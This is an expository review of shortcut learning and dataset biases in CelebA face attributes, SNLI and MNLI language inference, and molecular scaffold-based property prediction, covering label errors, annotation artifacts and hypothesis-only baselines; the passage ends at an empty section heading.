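# Dataset biases and shortcut learning in face recognition, language inference and molecular property prediction

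## What a shortcut is, and the three prediction tasks

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model bases its predictions on a cue that correlates with the right answer in its dataset but not elsewhere. For example, a network that sorts animal photographs may recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass predicted cows well enough in its training photographs. Researchers have studied the problem closely in three quite different tasks. Classifiers of face photographs can associate hair colour with gender. Classifiers of sentence pairs can take shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. Models that predict molecular properties can rely on a compound's core ring structure and neglect the rest of it.

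The common definition of shortcuts, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), is "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions. A decision rule is the mapping from input to output that a trained model implements. Nobody writes it down, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label (the right answer attached to each example) that holds in the dataset but need not hold where people use the model. The core feature is the part of the input that determines the label by the task's definition, such as hair colour when the task is to decide whether a person is blond. Spurious correlations are a property of the data, and a model trained on that data does not necessarily learn a shortcut from them.

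Shortcut learning has an older name, the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to involuntary movements of the person asking. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of spurious correlations by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), takes its name from the effect.

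### Why a held-out test set misses the shortcut

The usual way to check a model is to shuffle a dataset, set part of it aside, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the held-out part. The held-out examples are in-distribution (ID) data because they come from the same source and were selected in the same way as the training examples. Data drawn from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). An ID test detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples, because that model will do poorly on new ones, but it does not detect a shortcut, because the spurious correlation remains in both parts after the shuffle.

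Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on in-distribution pictures, so adding more of those pictures cannot distinguish them. Moving the shapes reveals whether a network relies on position, and varying their size would reveal whether it counts pixels. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the intended rule, though people assume it is. The choice of network also matters,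 because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken the position shortcut.

In real datasets, the correlation between cue and label usually has exceptions, and the held-out set contains them in the same small proportion as the training set. If a cue agrees with the label in 95% of examples, a model that uses only the cue scores about 95% on both sets and looks good to anyone who reads only the average.

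Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), has the same weakness. It adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write this average in terms of groups. A group is all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious cue, such as blond men. If P(g) is the share of group g in the data and L(g) is the mean loss within it, the average loss is the sum of P(g) × L(g) over all groups, while the worst-group loss is the largest L(g). A group that makes up 1% of the data adds only one percentage point to the average error even if the model gets every member wrong. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, reveals such errors. An ordinary held-out set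 is enough to compute it, but only if someone has already suspected the cue and labelled it, and if the data contain exceptions to the cue, which the star-and-moon data did not.

### Spurious with respect to what

Ye and colleagues also define spurious correlation formally. Each training input x has a label y and a spurious attribute a, which they call "non-predictive" of y. The spurious correlation is the association between y and a, provided that the same value of a occurs with more than one label in the training set. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) object, in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, since even a perfect one can be. The toy problem supports their objection, because position always predicted the label and the formal definition would therefore exclude a clear example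 of a shortcut.

Under their own definition, a correlation between the target and an input feature is spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. In their running example, a classifier relies on the background to separate waterbirds from landbirds. This correlation is "world-induced" because waterbirds do appear more often on water. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would be "sampling-induced" because it would come from how someone collected the data. The definition requires people to specify which features are relevant. If the task were to name the habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the spurious one.

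Whether a correlation is spurious depends on both the model's task and where the model will be used. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and then relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. The token would still help predict pneumonia at the original hospitals if their rates stayed the same, but it is useless elsewhere. The 2026 survey defines spurious features in a similar way, as those whose correlations with the label tend to change when real-world data shift. Researchers still dispute some cases even when the task and the setting are specified.

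### Faces: CelebA

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities. A professional labelling company marked each photograph yes or no for forty attributes, including blond hair, eyeglasses, smiling and male. A model receives the pixels of one photograph and predicts, for example, whether the person has blond hair. The definition of blond hair doesn't involve gender, but the two are correlated in the dataset.

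Liu and colleagues divided the photographs by person. They used the photographs of 8,000 people to train their neural networks, those of another 1,000 to train the final classifiers, and those of the last 1,000 to test the system, which reached 95% accuracy on blond hair and 98% on male. Because the people in the test pictures did not appear in training, the system cannot have reached this accuracy by remembering individual faces. But the training and test pictures all show celebrities in front of professional photographers, so both sets share whatever is peculiar to such pictures. To check the part of the system that finds the face in the image, they did use photographs from another source, 3,876 that ordinary users had taken with mobile phones.

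In a side result, they grouped the attributes by their weights in the network's last layer and found that attributes which occur together, such as "attractive" and "heavy makeup", had similar weights. They presented this as a sign that the network had captured relations between attributes. One would also expect similar weights if the network used evidence for one attribute to predict another, though similar weights alone do not prove that it did.

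### Sentence pairs: SNLI and MNLI

In natural language inference (NLI), a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels their relationship as entailment (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true), contradiction (it must be false) or neutral (it could be either). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 sentence pairs described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed online workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new sentences, one for each label. The instructions gave the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

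In language inference, the core feature is the relation between the meanings of the premise and the hypothesis, which is harder to identify than hair colour. A model can instead rely on the words they share, which are easier to detect. The lexical overlap heuristic is the false rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made only of words from the premise. For example, "The dog chased the cat" contains every word of "The cat chased the dog" but does not entail it.

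*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre corpus, MNLI, because SNLI draws all its premises from captions. MNLI's 433,000 pairs cover ten genres, from telephone calls to government reports. The training data and the "matched" test set use five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set uses the other five. Models did almost as well on the mismatched set as on the matched one. ESIM, one of the strongest networks of the time, scored 72.1% on mismatched pairs and 72.3% on matched pairs. However, the mismatched set is OOD only in the sources of its premises. Workers wrote the hypotheses for the training data and both test sets to the same kind of instructions, so any habit they had when inventing a false sentence appears in all three. The near-equal scores are therefore good evidence that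 a change of genre did little harm, but they don't show whether models relied on shortcuts that come from the way people wrote the hypotheses.

### Molecules: structures, scaffolds and fingerprints

In molecular property prediction, a model takes a compound's structure and predicts a property that a laboratory would otherwise have to measure. *MoleculeNet* (Wu, Ramsundar and colleagues, 2017) brings together 17 datasets for this task, with more than 700,000 compounds. One of them, ESOL, gives the solubility in water of 1,128 compounds. Another, HIV, records whether each of 41,127 compounds stopped the virus from replicating. *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (2026) still uses seven of the 17 datasets, and *What drives performance in molecular MPNNs?* (2026) uses ten.

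Active compounds are rare. In the HIV test set, a model that always predicted "inactive" would be right about 97% of the time, so researchers usually report ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random active compound above a random inactive one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The suspected shortcut in these datasets is the scaffold, meaning a molecule's rings and the chains that link them, without the side chains. *The properties of known drugs. 1. Molecular frameworks* (Bemis and Murcko, 1996) introduced this definition. *Murcko Scaffolds Tutorial* (Monat, 2025) gives the example Cc1cc(Oc2nccc(CCCC)c2)ccc1, written in SMILES, a notation that represents structures as text. This molecule has two six-membered rings, one all carbon and one with a nitrogen atom, joined by an oxygen atom. A single carbon (a methyl group) is attached to the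 first ring and a chain of four carbons (a butyl group) to the second. Removing the methyl and butyl groups leaves the scaffold, which is the two rings and the oxygen between them. Replacing the butyl group with another ringless side chain does not change the scaffold, though the compound may behave quite differently.

Bemis and Murcko found 1,179 frameworks among 5,120 drugs when they ignored atom and bond types, but the 32 most common accounted for half of the drugs. *Scaffold Generator* points out that a small change within a ring yields a new scaffold, so two very similar molecules can end up in different classes. Scaffolds are also a less clear-cut example of a shortcut than gender in CelebA, because the rings are part of the structure that determines what a molecule does. Relying on them becomes a shortcut when a model neglects the side chains that also matter.

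Many models take the structure as input in the form of a fingerprint, a list of bits that records which small substructures a molecule contains. To make the common type (ECFP), a program gives each non-hydrogen atom an identifier, then extends outward along the bonds and gives each larger fragment an identifier too. It maps every identifier to a position in a fixed-length list and sets that bit to 1. Chemists compare two fingerprints by Tanimoto similarity, the number of bits set in both divided by the number set in either. If one fingerprint has 40 bits set, another has 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

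This measure shows how close a same-source test can be to its training data. Wu and colleagues recommend a random split for ESOL, and *Lo-Hi* (2023) reports that 76% of the resulting test molecules have a training molecule with similarity above 0.4. The usual remedy is a scaffold split, in which no scaffold occurs in both training and test molecules. *What drives performance in molecular MPNNs?* treats such a split as a test of out-of-distribution generalisation. But a scaffold split is a partial remedy at best. Wu and colleagues recommend one for the HIV dataset, where *Lo-Hi* still found that 56% of test molecules had a training molecule with similarity above 0.4.

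### Three claims that need separate evidence

The sentence "The classifier fails on blond men because it goes by gender" contains three claims: that hair colour and gender are correlated in the data, that the model uses this correlation, and that using it causes the failure.

Researchers can establish the correlation by counting labels, without a model. Whether a model uses the correlation depends on the model. The convolutional network in the toy problem, for example, could not have exploited the telltale positions, even though its training pictures would have contained the same ones. To show that a model uses the cue, researchers need to test it on examples in which the cue and the core feature disagree, or change only the cue and see whether the prediction changes.

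Cause is the hardest of the three to establish, because accuracy on new data can fall for many reasons. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM scored 60.7% on SNLI after training on MNLI, against 86.7% after training on SNLI itself. A shortcut could explain some of that gap, but so could SNLI's captions, which are shorter than MNLI's premises and more often fragments than full sentences. Similarly, a face classifier may do badly on blond men because its training data included few of them, and a molecular model may do badly on a new scaffold because the compound contains substructures absent from its training data. To make a convincing case that a shortcut is the cause, researchers have to rule out such explanations, for instance by removing the model's reliance on the cue while holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the errors go away.

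## Counting the correlations in the datasets

The claim that the correlation exists in the data is the easiest of the three to check, and the counts that establish it also give some idea of how the correlation arose.

### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

In the blond-hair task, two of CelebA's forty labels divide the photographs into four groups. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, give the numbers for the 162,770 training photographs:

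| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Share blond | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Women make up 94% of the blond people but only 52% of the others. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) reports that the test set has 180 blond men among 19,962 photographs, or 0.9%, almost exactly their share of the training set.

Very few men in CelebA are blond, but most women aren't blond either. A classifier given only the person's gender could therefore do no better than to answer "not blond" every time, which is right for 85% of the training photographs. But the odds of being blond are about 1 to 3 for a woman and 1 to 48 for a man, a fifteenfold difference, so gender should help a good deal when the classifier also uses hair color and the hair is somewhere between dark blond and light brown.

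The reason for the correlation is less clear. Steinmann and colleagues would call it world-induced if women have blond hair or dye it blond more often than men, and sampling-induced if blond women are over-represented among photographed celebrities. It is probably some of each. Separating the two would require comparing CelebA's counts with photographs from another source.

Other cues also correlate with blond hair, and Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, counted two of them across all 202,599 photographs. Of the blond people, 46% have wavy hair, against 29% of the rest. Only 166 of the 29,983 blond people (0.55%) are bald or wear a hat, against 8.2% of the rest. The paper's text gives 0.05% for the blond people, but these counts come from its table. A person without hair can't have blond hair, so a model that used baldness would be following the definition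 of the task. A hat is closer to an ordinary spurious cue, though it may also hide the hair. Noohdani and colleagues also noticed that short hair is less often blond, but they had to judge this by eye because CelebA has no label for hair length.

If men in the photographs mostly have short hair, a model that does badly on blond men might be relying on short hair, facial features, or both, and the four-group table would look the same in each case. Counting blond hair separately among short-haired and long-haired women would help distinguish these cases, but it would require new labels.

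### How far the CelebA labels can be trusted

All of these counts depend on labels from a company whose procedure Liu and colleagues did not describe. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) checked the labels, starting by having two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA photographs. The two disagreed about eyeglasses in 3 photographs, gender in 23 and blond hair in 101. They disagreed about high cheekbones in 512, about as many as if both had chosen at random.

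Next they looked for photographs that appear in CelebA twice, perhaps with different brightness or cropping, and found 5,068 such pairs. The two copies should have identical labels. The blond label was noticeably less consistent than the gender label, differing in 112 pairs compared with only 12. Still, the blond labels are far from random, since randomly assigned labels with the same overall share of blond people would have differed in about 1,350 pairs.

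Neither check measures errors, because two people can agree on a wrong answer. Wu, Bezold and colleagues therefore audited the twelve attributes on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time. For each attribute, two people settled on the correct label for at least 500 photographs originally labelled as having it and at least 500 labelled as lacking it. The label was wrong for 4.2% of photographs labelled male and 0.18% of those not labelled male. The error rate was 5.8% for photographs labelled as showing a hat and 43.4% for those labelled bald. Blond hair did not reach the 95% threshold, so the audit did not measure its error rate.

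It isn't clear what an error rate would mean for blond hair, because people can't always tell whether hair is blond. *SpurLens*, a 2025 paper on spurious cues in models that process both images and text, examined cases in which such a model contradicted CelebA's hair labels, and reports that in many of them people could not tell the true colour. O'Mahony and colleagues took 3,839 training photographs about which their own classifier was unsure and asked BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, "Is this person blonde?" Its answers contradicted 1,679 of the labels (44%), but the photographs were chosen for being difficult, and the sample printed in the paper contains both plain mistakes and hair of a debatable colour.

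*A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more incorrect labels. Each image has forty labels, so if every label had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 33% of images would contain a mistake. The estimate is therefore compatible with quite accurate labels for some attributes, and it is weak evidence of how accurate the blond hair labels are.

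Small error rates matter for small groups. Suppose that 4.2% of the 68,261 training photographs labeled male really show women, and that these women are blond as often as the other women in CelebA. Then about 690 of the 1,387 "blond men" would be women. The true number is probably lower, since the 4.2% comes from 21 photographs in a sample of 500, and the women the company mistook for men may well have had short or hidden hair. Still, the labels of blond men, the group that breaks the correlation, deserve the most suspicion. Removing such mistakes would strengthen the correlation between gender and blond hair, because even fewer men would be blond.

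### Words that give away the label

The company that labelled CelebA described existing photographs, whereas the workers who built SNLI and MNLI were given a label and had to write a sentence to fit it. Their writing habits therefore created correlations between wording and label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred some of these habits from word counts.

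One of their examples starts from a caption about a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailment, the worker wrote that there are at least three people on the dock, which drops the details and replaces an exact number with a vague one. For the neutral sentence, the worker added a purpose, saying that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family. For the contradiction, the worker used "not" to say that the woman takes no money. These are sensible choices for someone who has to write many sentences quickly.

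The same patterns appear throughout the dataset. Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal" and "instrument" where the caption had "dog" and "guitar". Neutral ones add adjectives, superlatives and reasons. Contradictions often use negation or mention an activity that rules out most others, such as sleeping. The word "cat" is also a sign of contradiction, presumably because so many captions are about dogs. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of this, since SNLI's sample answers about the two dogs contained a general word ("animals") and a purpose ("to catch a stick").

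To find the most telling words, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word w and each label c:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and p(w) and p(c) are their separate probabilities. The PMI is zero if the word and the label are independent and positive if they occur together more often than they would if independent. With three equally common labels, a word that appears only in contradictions has a PMI of log 3, whether it occurs three times or three thousand. To keep rare words from filling the top of the list, Gururangan and colleagues first added 100 to every count. The word with three occurrences then has counts of 100, 100 and 103 and a PMI close to zero, while the word with three thousand has counts of 100, 100 and 3,100 and a PMI still close to log 3.

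The clearest result concerns negation. In MNLI, "never", "no" and "nothing" are among the five words most strongly tied to contradiction, but "no" occurs in only 7.6% of contradictions and "never" in 5.0%. In SNLI, "nobody" is a very strong sign of contradiction but occurs in only 0.1% of contradictions. A model would have to learn many such cues to identify a large share of contradictions, and Gururangan and colleagues conclude that workers relied on a variety of tricks.

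Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a simpler statistic, the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w). They call a word with a very high share a "give-away", since anyone who sees it can guess the label without reading the premise. The statistic is easy to interpret, but without smoothing, a word that occurs only once in the dataset gets a share of 100%. Negation words also correlate with contradiction by this measure. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, note that "nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty" are among the ten words with the highest share of contradictions in SNLI.

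Negative words are much more common in MNLI's hypotheses than in SNLI's. Mendelson and Belinkov listed 27 such words, including contractions such as "didn't". Judging by the sizes of the datasets they built from the list, about 12,600 hypotheses in SNLI's training set (roughly 2%) contain one, compared with about 63,000 in MNLI's (roughly 15%). One likely reason is that people seldom describe a photograph by what isn't in it, while negation is common in telephone calls and government reports.

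Sentence length is another cue. Half of SNLI's hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments, since extra details make a sentence longer and generalising tends to make it shorter. The association is weaker in MNLI.

These correlations, unlike the errors in CelebA, can exist even when every label is correct. A sentence with "not" in it can really contradict its premise, and the problem is only how often the word and the label occur together. The problem also doesn't come entirely from asking people to write sentences to order. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work on SICK, a dataset whose makers generated the sentences by rule and asked workers only to judge them. Negation and word overlap were also highly predictive of the label in that dataset.

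### Shared words as a sign of entailment

Deleting part of the premise is an even quicker way to write an entailed sentence. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. Because the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of such hypotheses are entailments.

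In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training pairs to which the lexical overlap heuristic applies. The premise entails the hypothesis, as the heuristic predicts, in 2,158 pairs and does not in 261, so the heuristic is right for 89% of these pairs. They also counted pairs for two narrower rules. The first is that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words, which 1,274 pairs support and 72 contradict. The second is that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause, which 1,004 pairs support and 58 contradict. The pairs counted for these two rules are subsets of those in the first count, so the three results are not independent evidence.

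A model may learn less from the 261 exceptions than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label all of these correctly by adding a rule that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction, and still rely on shared words everywhere else. That leaves 128 exceptions, and the heuristic gives the correct label for 94% of the remaining pairs. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that exceptions would be scarce in any dataset that crowdworkers write in this way, because they are scarce even in MNLI, which covers a range of genres.

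The 2,419 pairs make up less than 1% of MNLI, so learning the heuristic adds little to a model's average accuracy, and getting the exceptions wrong takes little away. The total also depends on how the pairs are counted. Mendelson and Belinkov looked for MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and the size of their dataset implies about 9,270 of them, nearly four times as many. The difference presumably comes from details such as the treatment of punctuation, capital letters and repeated words. They did not publish a breakdown by label, so we can't tell whether the ratio of 2,158 to 261 would hold under their definition. The counts for SNLI agree much better. Mendelson and Belinkov's dataset implies about 17,700 such pairs, and the percentages from Gururangan and colleagues imply about 17,000.

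### Why molecules come in families

In chemistry, the clustering results from good practice. When initial tests identify a compound with some of the desired activity, medicinal chemists usually keep its core and change the attached groups a few at a time, so that they can attribute any change in activity to the groups they replaced. They call the resulting compounds an analogue series. *Automatic Identification of Analogue Series from Large Compound Data Sets* describes such series as the basis of lead optimisation, the stage of drug discovery in which chemists improve a promising compound's activity and other properties, such as absorption and toxicity.

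A series that survives the whole process can grow to hundreds of compounds, according to *Computational analysis, alignment and extension of analogue series from medicinal chemistry*. Chemists abandon other series because the compounds are toxic or because none of the changes makes much difference, and start again from another active compound. As a result, datasets contain families of closely related compounds, and chemists choose which families to enlarge partly by how active the first members were. That alone should give large families more than their share of active compounds. The structures also reflect the chemists who made them, enough that researchers have tried to predict a compound's authors from its structure.

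*Computational design of new molecular scaffolds for medicinal chemistry, part II* extracted 22,015 analogue series from version 22 of ChEMBL, a public database of compounds and their measured activities. The series contain 133,441 compounds with reliable activity data, an average of six per series. In 71% of the series the compounds differ at only one position, and these series account for 38% of the compounds, or about three each. The other series average about thirteen compounds. *Analog Accessibility Score (AAscore) for Rational Compound Selection* later grouped 1.88 million compounds from version 31 into 241,736 series and selected one hundred large ones with dissimilar cores, which had between 40 and 433 members.

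An analogue series can contain more than one Bemis–Murcko scaffold, because chemists may attach a group that includes a ring, which creates a new scaffold. The most useful scaffold counts are in *Unraveling Key Elements Underlying Molecular Property Prediction* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which uses ChEMBL data on proteins relevant to opioid drugs. For the μ opioid receptor, the main target of morphine, 13.1% of the scaffolds account for 46.1% of the molecules. These 213 scaffolds average nearly eight molecules each, while the remaining 1,400 or so average between one and two. For CYP3A4, a liver enzyme that breaks down many drugs, 7.2% of the scaffolds account for 25.2% of the molecules.

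Deng and colleagues, however, chose these scaffolds because their molecules differ at least a hundredfold in potency, not because of their size. A scaffold with many molecules is more likely to meet that condition. The 213 largest scaffolds would show an even stronger concentration, since they hold the most molecules of any 213.

Lead optimisation cannot be the only cause of such concentration. *Chemical Language Models for Natural Products* (2026) examined a million natural products (compounds made by living things) and found that their scaffolds follow Zipf's law, with the most common occurring about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. Organisms also make many variants of a few core structures, though chemists' choices about which compounds to isolate may contribute to the pattern.

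### Whether activity follows the scaffold

A scaffold can work as a shortcut only if the molecules that share it also tend to share a label. *Scaffold-Induced Molecular Graph (SIMG)* (2021) found an extreme case among about 3,000 compounds tested against JAK2, an enzyme involved in immune signalling. All the compounds with one ring structure were active, and all those with another scaffold were less active. Within that dataset, anyone who recognises either structure can predict the result without looking at the side chains.

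The evidence for MoleculeNet is less direct. Deng and colleagues split several of its datasets, along with the opioid data, into training, validation and test sets, both at random and by scaffold. They then compared the distributions of labels in these sets using the Kolmogorov D statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gaps were typically larger after the scaffold split. If activity were unrelated to scaffold, keeping scaffolds together should have made no systematic difference, so they infer that molecules with the same scaffold tend to have similar properties. This establishes a correlation, but it doesn't show how much of the variation in activity the scaffold accounts for, or how many of the active compounds in the HIV dataset (3.5% of the total) belong to a few families.

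ChEMBL's series suggest a similar link between structure and target. In 57% of the series in version 22, all recorded activity concerns a single target. A model could learn to associate a particular core with a particular protein. But chemists working on one protein may never test their compounds on another, and a missing measurement isn't evidence of inactivity, so some of these cores are probably less specific than the records suggest.

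The opioid counts also show that a scaffold can only partly predict activity. Nearly half of the molecules for the μ opioid receptor belong to scaffolds within which potency varies at least a hundredfold. A model that predicted the same potency for every molecule with a given scaffold would make large errors on some molecules, even in its training data. The scaffold seems to be informative about the average potency of a family but unreliable for individual molecules.

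### From a count to a model's behaviour

These counts don't show whether a model uses a cue, and the strength of a correlation is a poor guide to whether it will. Noohdani and colleagues compared two artificial datasets. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training pictures. In Dominoes, each picture joins a photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten zero or one, and the digit matches the vehicle in 90% of cases. They trained a network on each dataset and computed heatmaps, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to the prediction. The network gave more weight to the bird than to the background in Waterbirds, but more to the digit than to the vehicle in Dominoes, even though the digit matched the vehicle less often than the background matched the bird. They attribute this to networks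 relying more on whichever part makes the label easier to predict, since a zero is much easier to tell from a one than a car is from a truck. Heatmaps are only rough evidence of what a network relies on, but the comparison is enough to show why the frequency of a correlation can't be used alone to predict a model's behaviour.

Counting covers only labeled attributes, so it can also miss a cue. Researchers found the hair length cue in CelebA by looking at the pictures.

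## Models that see only part of the input

Training a model on only part of the input can reveal cues that nobody thought to look for, because any accuracy it reaches must come from the part that remains. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps: choosing a part of the input, reducing all training and test examples to that part, training a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and testing it on the reduced test set. The usual comparison is with the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

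The method suits inputs with separate parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis, or a protein and a compound that may bind to it. It is harder to apply to a face photograph because the hair and face are in the same image.

### Guessing the label without the premise

A hypothesis such as "A man is sleeping" has no correct label on its own. Gururangan and colleagues nevertheless trained a model on the hypotheses alone, using fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak and colleagues did the same with InferSent, a neural network that processes the words in order.

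| | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| InferSent, hypothesis only | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

(InferSent's MNLI figures are for the development sets, because the test labels were not public.)

These accuracies somewhat overstate how many hypotheses can be labelled without the premise, since random guessing is right a third of the time. FastText would get the same accuracies by labelling about half the hypotheses in SNLI and 30% in MNLI correctly and guessing the rest at random. More powerful networks are only slightly more accurate. Feng and colleagues got 70.1% on SNLI with BERT, a network pretrained on a large amount of text, so most of the usable information is probably in individual words and short phrases.

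Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only classifiers on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. On SPR, their classifier scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models with the full input was 80.6%. But the SPR hypotheses include sentences like "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which is likely to be true whatever the premise says. They accept that using such background knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language. A high score without the premise is therefore not always caused by a quirk in the dataset, although it's hard to see what background knowledge would connect the word "cat" with contradiction.

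### The hard subsets

Gururangan and colleagues called a test example easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard otherwise. They then tested three strong models of the time, all trained on both the premise and the hypothesis. The best model, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The other two models showed similar gaps.

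They concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis. That is plausible, but the two subsets also differ in other ways. For example, pairs with a wrong or debatable label are more likely to end up in the hard subset, and any model would do worse on those. DIIN also got 72.7% of the hard examples right, even though fastText got all of them wrong by construction, so DIIN almost certainly got much of its accuracy from the premise.

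The hard subsets also contain artifacts. If the contradictions containing "no" are all easy, the word occurs in the hard subset mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a cue for those labels. *HypoNLI* (2020) deliberately uses this reversal. In its hard examples, every strong cue in the hypothesis points away from the correct label, so a model that follows the cues should get them wrong. Researchers have also continued to use the original subsets, and Mendelson and Belinkov tested their debiased models on hard examples from both datasets.

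### Hypotheses written by language models

One possible explanation for the clues is that crowdworkers wrote in a hurry. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral instead of to crowdworkers, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. In a quality check, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with the intended label for 94% of a sample from GPT-4, compared with 93% for SNLI and 84% for Mistral, the lowest of the three models.

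But the labels in the machine-written datasets were much easier to guess. BERT classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached 86–96% accuracy on them, compared with 72% on SNLI. A simple classifier that saw only the ten most informative words exceeded 60% on each machine-written dataset but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

The language models often repeated themselves. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 wrote, which has only about 44,500 contradictions. Some of their habits also match the crowdworkers', and a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%). The instructions may be partly responsible, because the prompt's example of an entailment begins with "There", which is a strong sign of entailment in the Mistral and GPT-4 data but not in SNLI. These language models date from 2023,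 and newer ones may write more varied sentences, but the experiment is good evidence that replacing crowdworkers with language models does not by itself remove the clues.

### What a low score can miss

A dataset may still contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only model does no better than guessing. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. For example, the pair A and B meant entailment, A and F contradiction, and A and D neutral. They chose the pairs so that neither word alone predicted the label. A model that sees both sentences can get every example right from the code words, without understanding either sentence, but a model that sees only one sentence can't use them.

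They also found a natural example in SNLI. They gave their hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, which raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. This amounts to solving 15% of the examples it had got wrong. For instance, the extra word "camera" led it to label "The young boy is crying" correctly as a contradiction. The most similar training examples involved children smiling at a camera. The lexical overlap heuristic is another shortcut that a hypothesis-only model cannot detect, because finding shared words requires both sentences.

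A low score can also mean that the test was too weak. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two 27-billion-parameter chat models scored between 21% and 29% without the premise, below the 33% expected from guessing, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But the models could not have learned the dataset's artifacts unless they were first trained on its hypotheses and labels. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall. If F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral", a sensible answer when the premise is missing, gets only 17%, so a score below 33% is not surprising.

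### Whether full models use the premise

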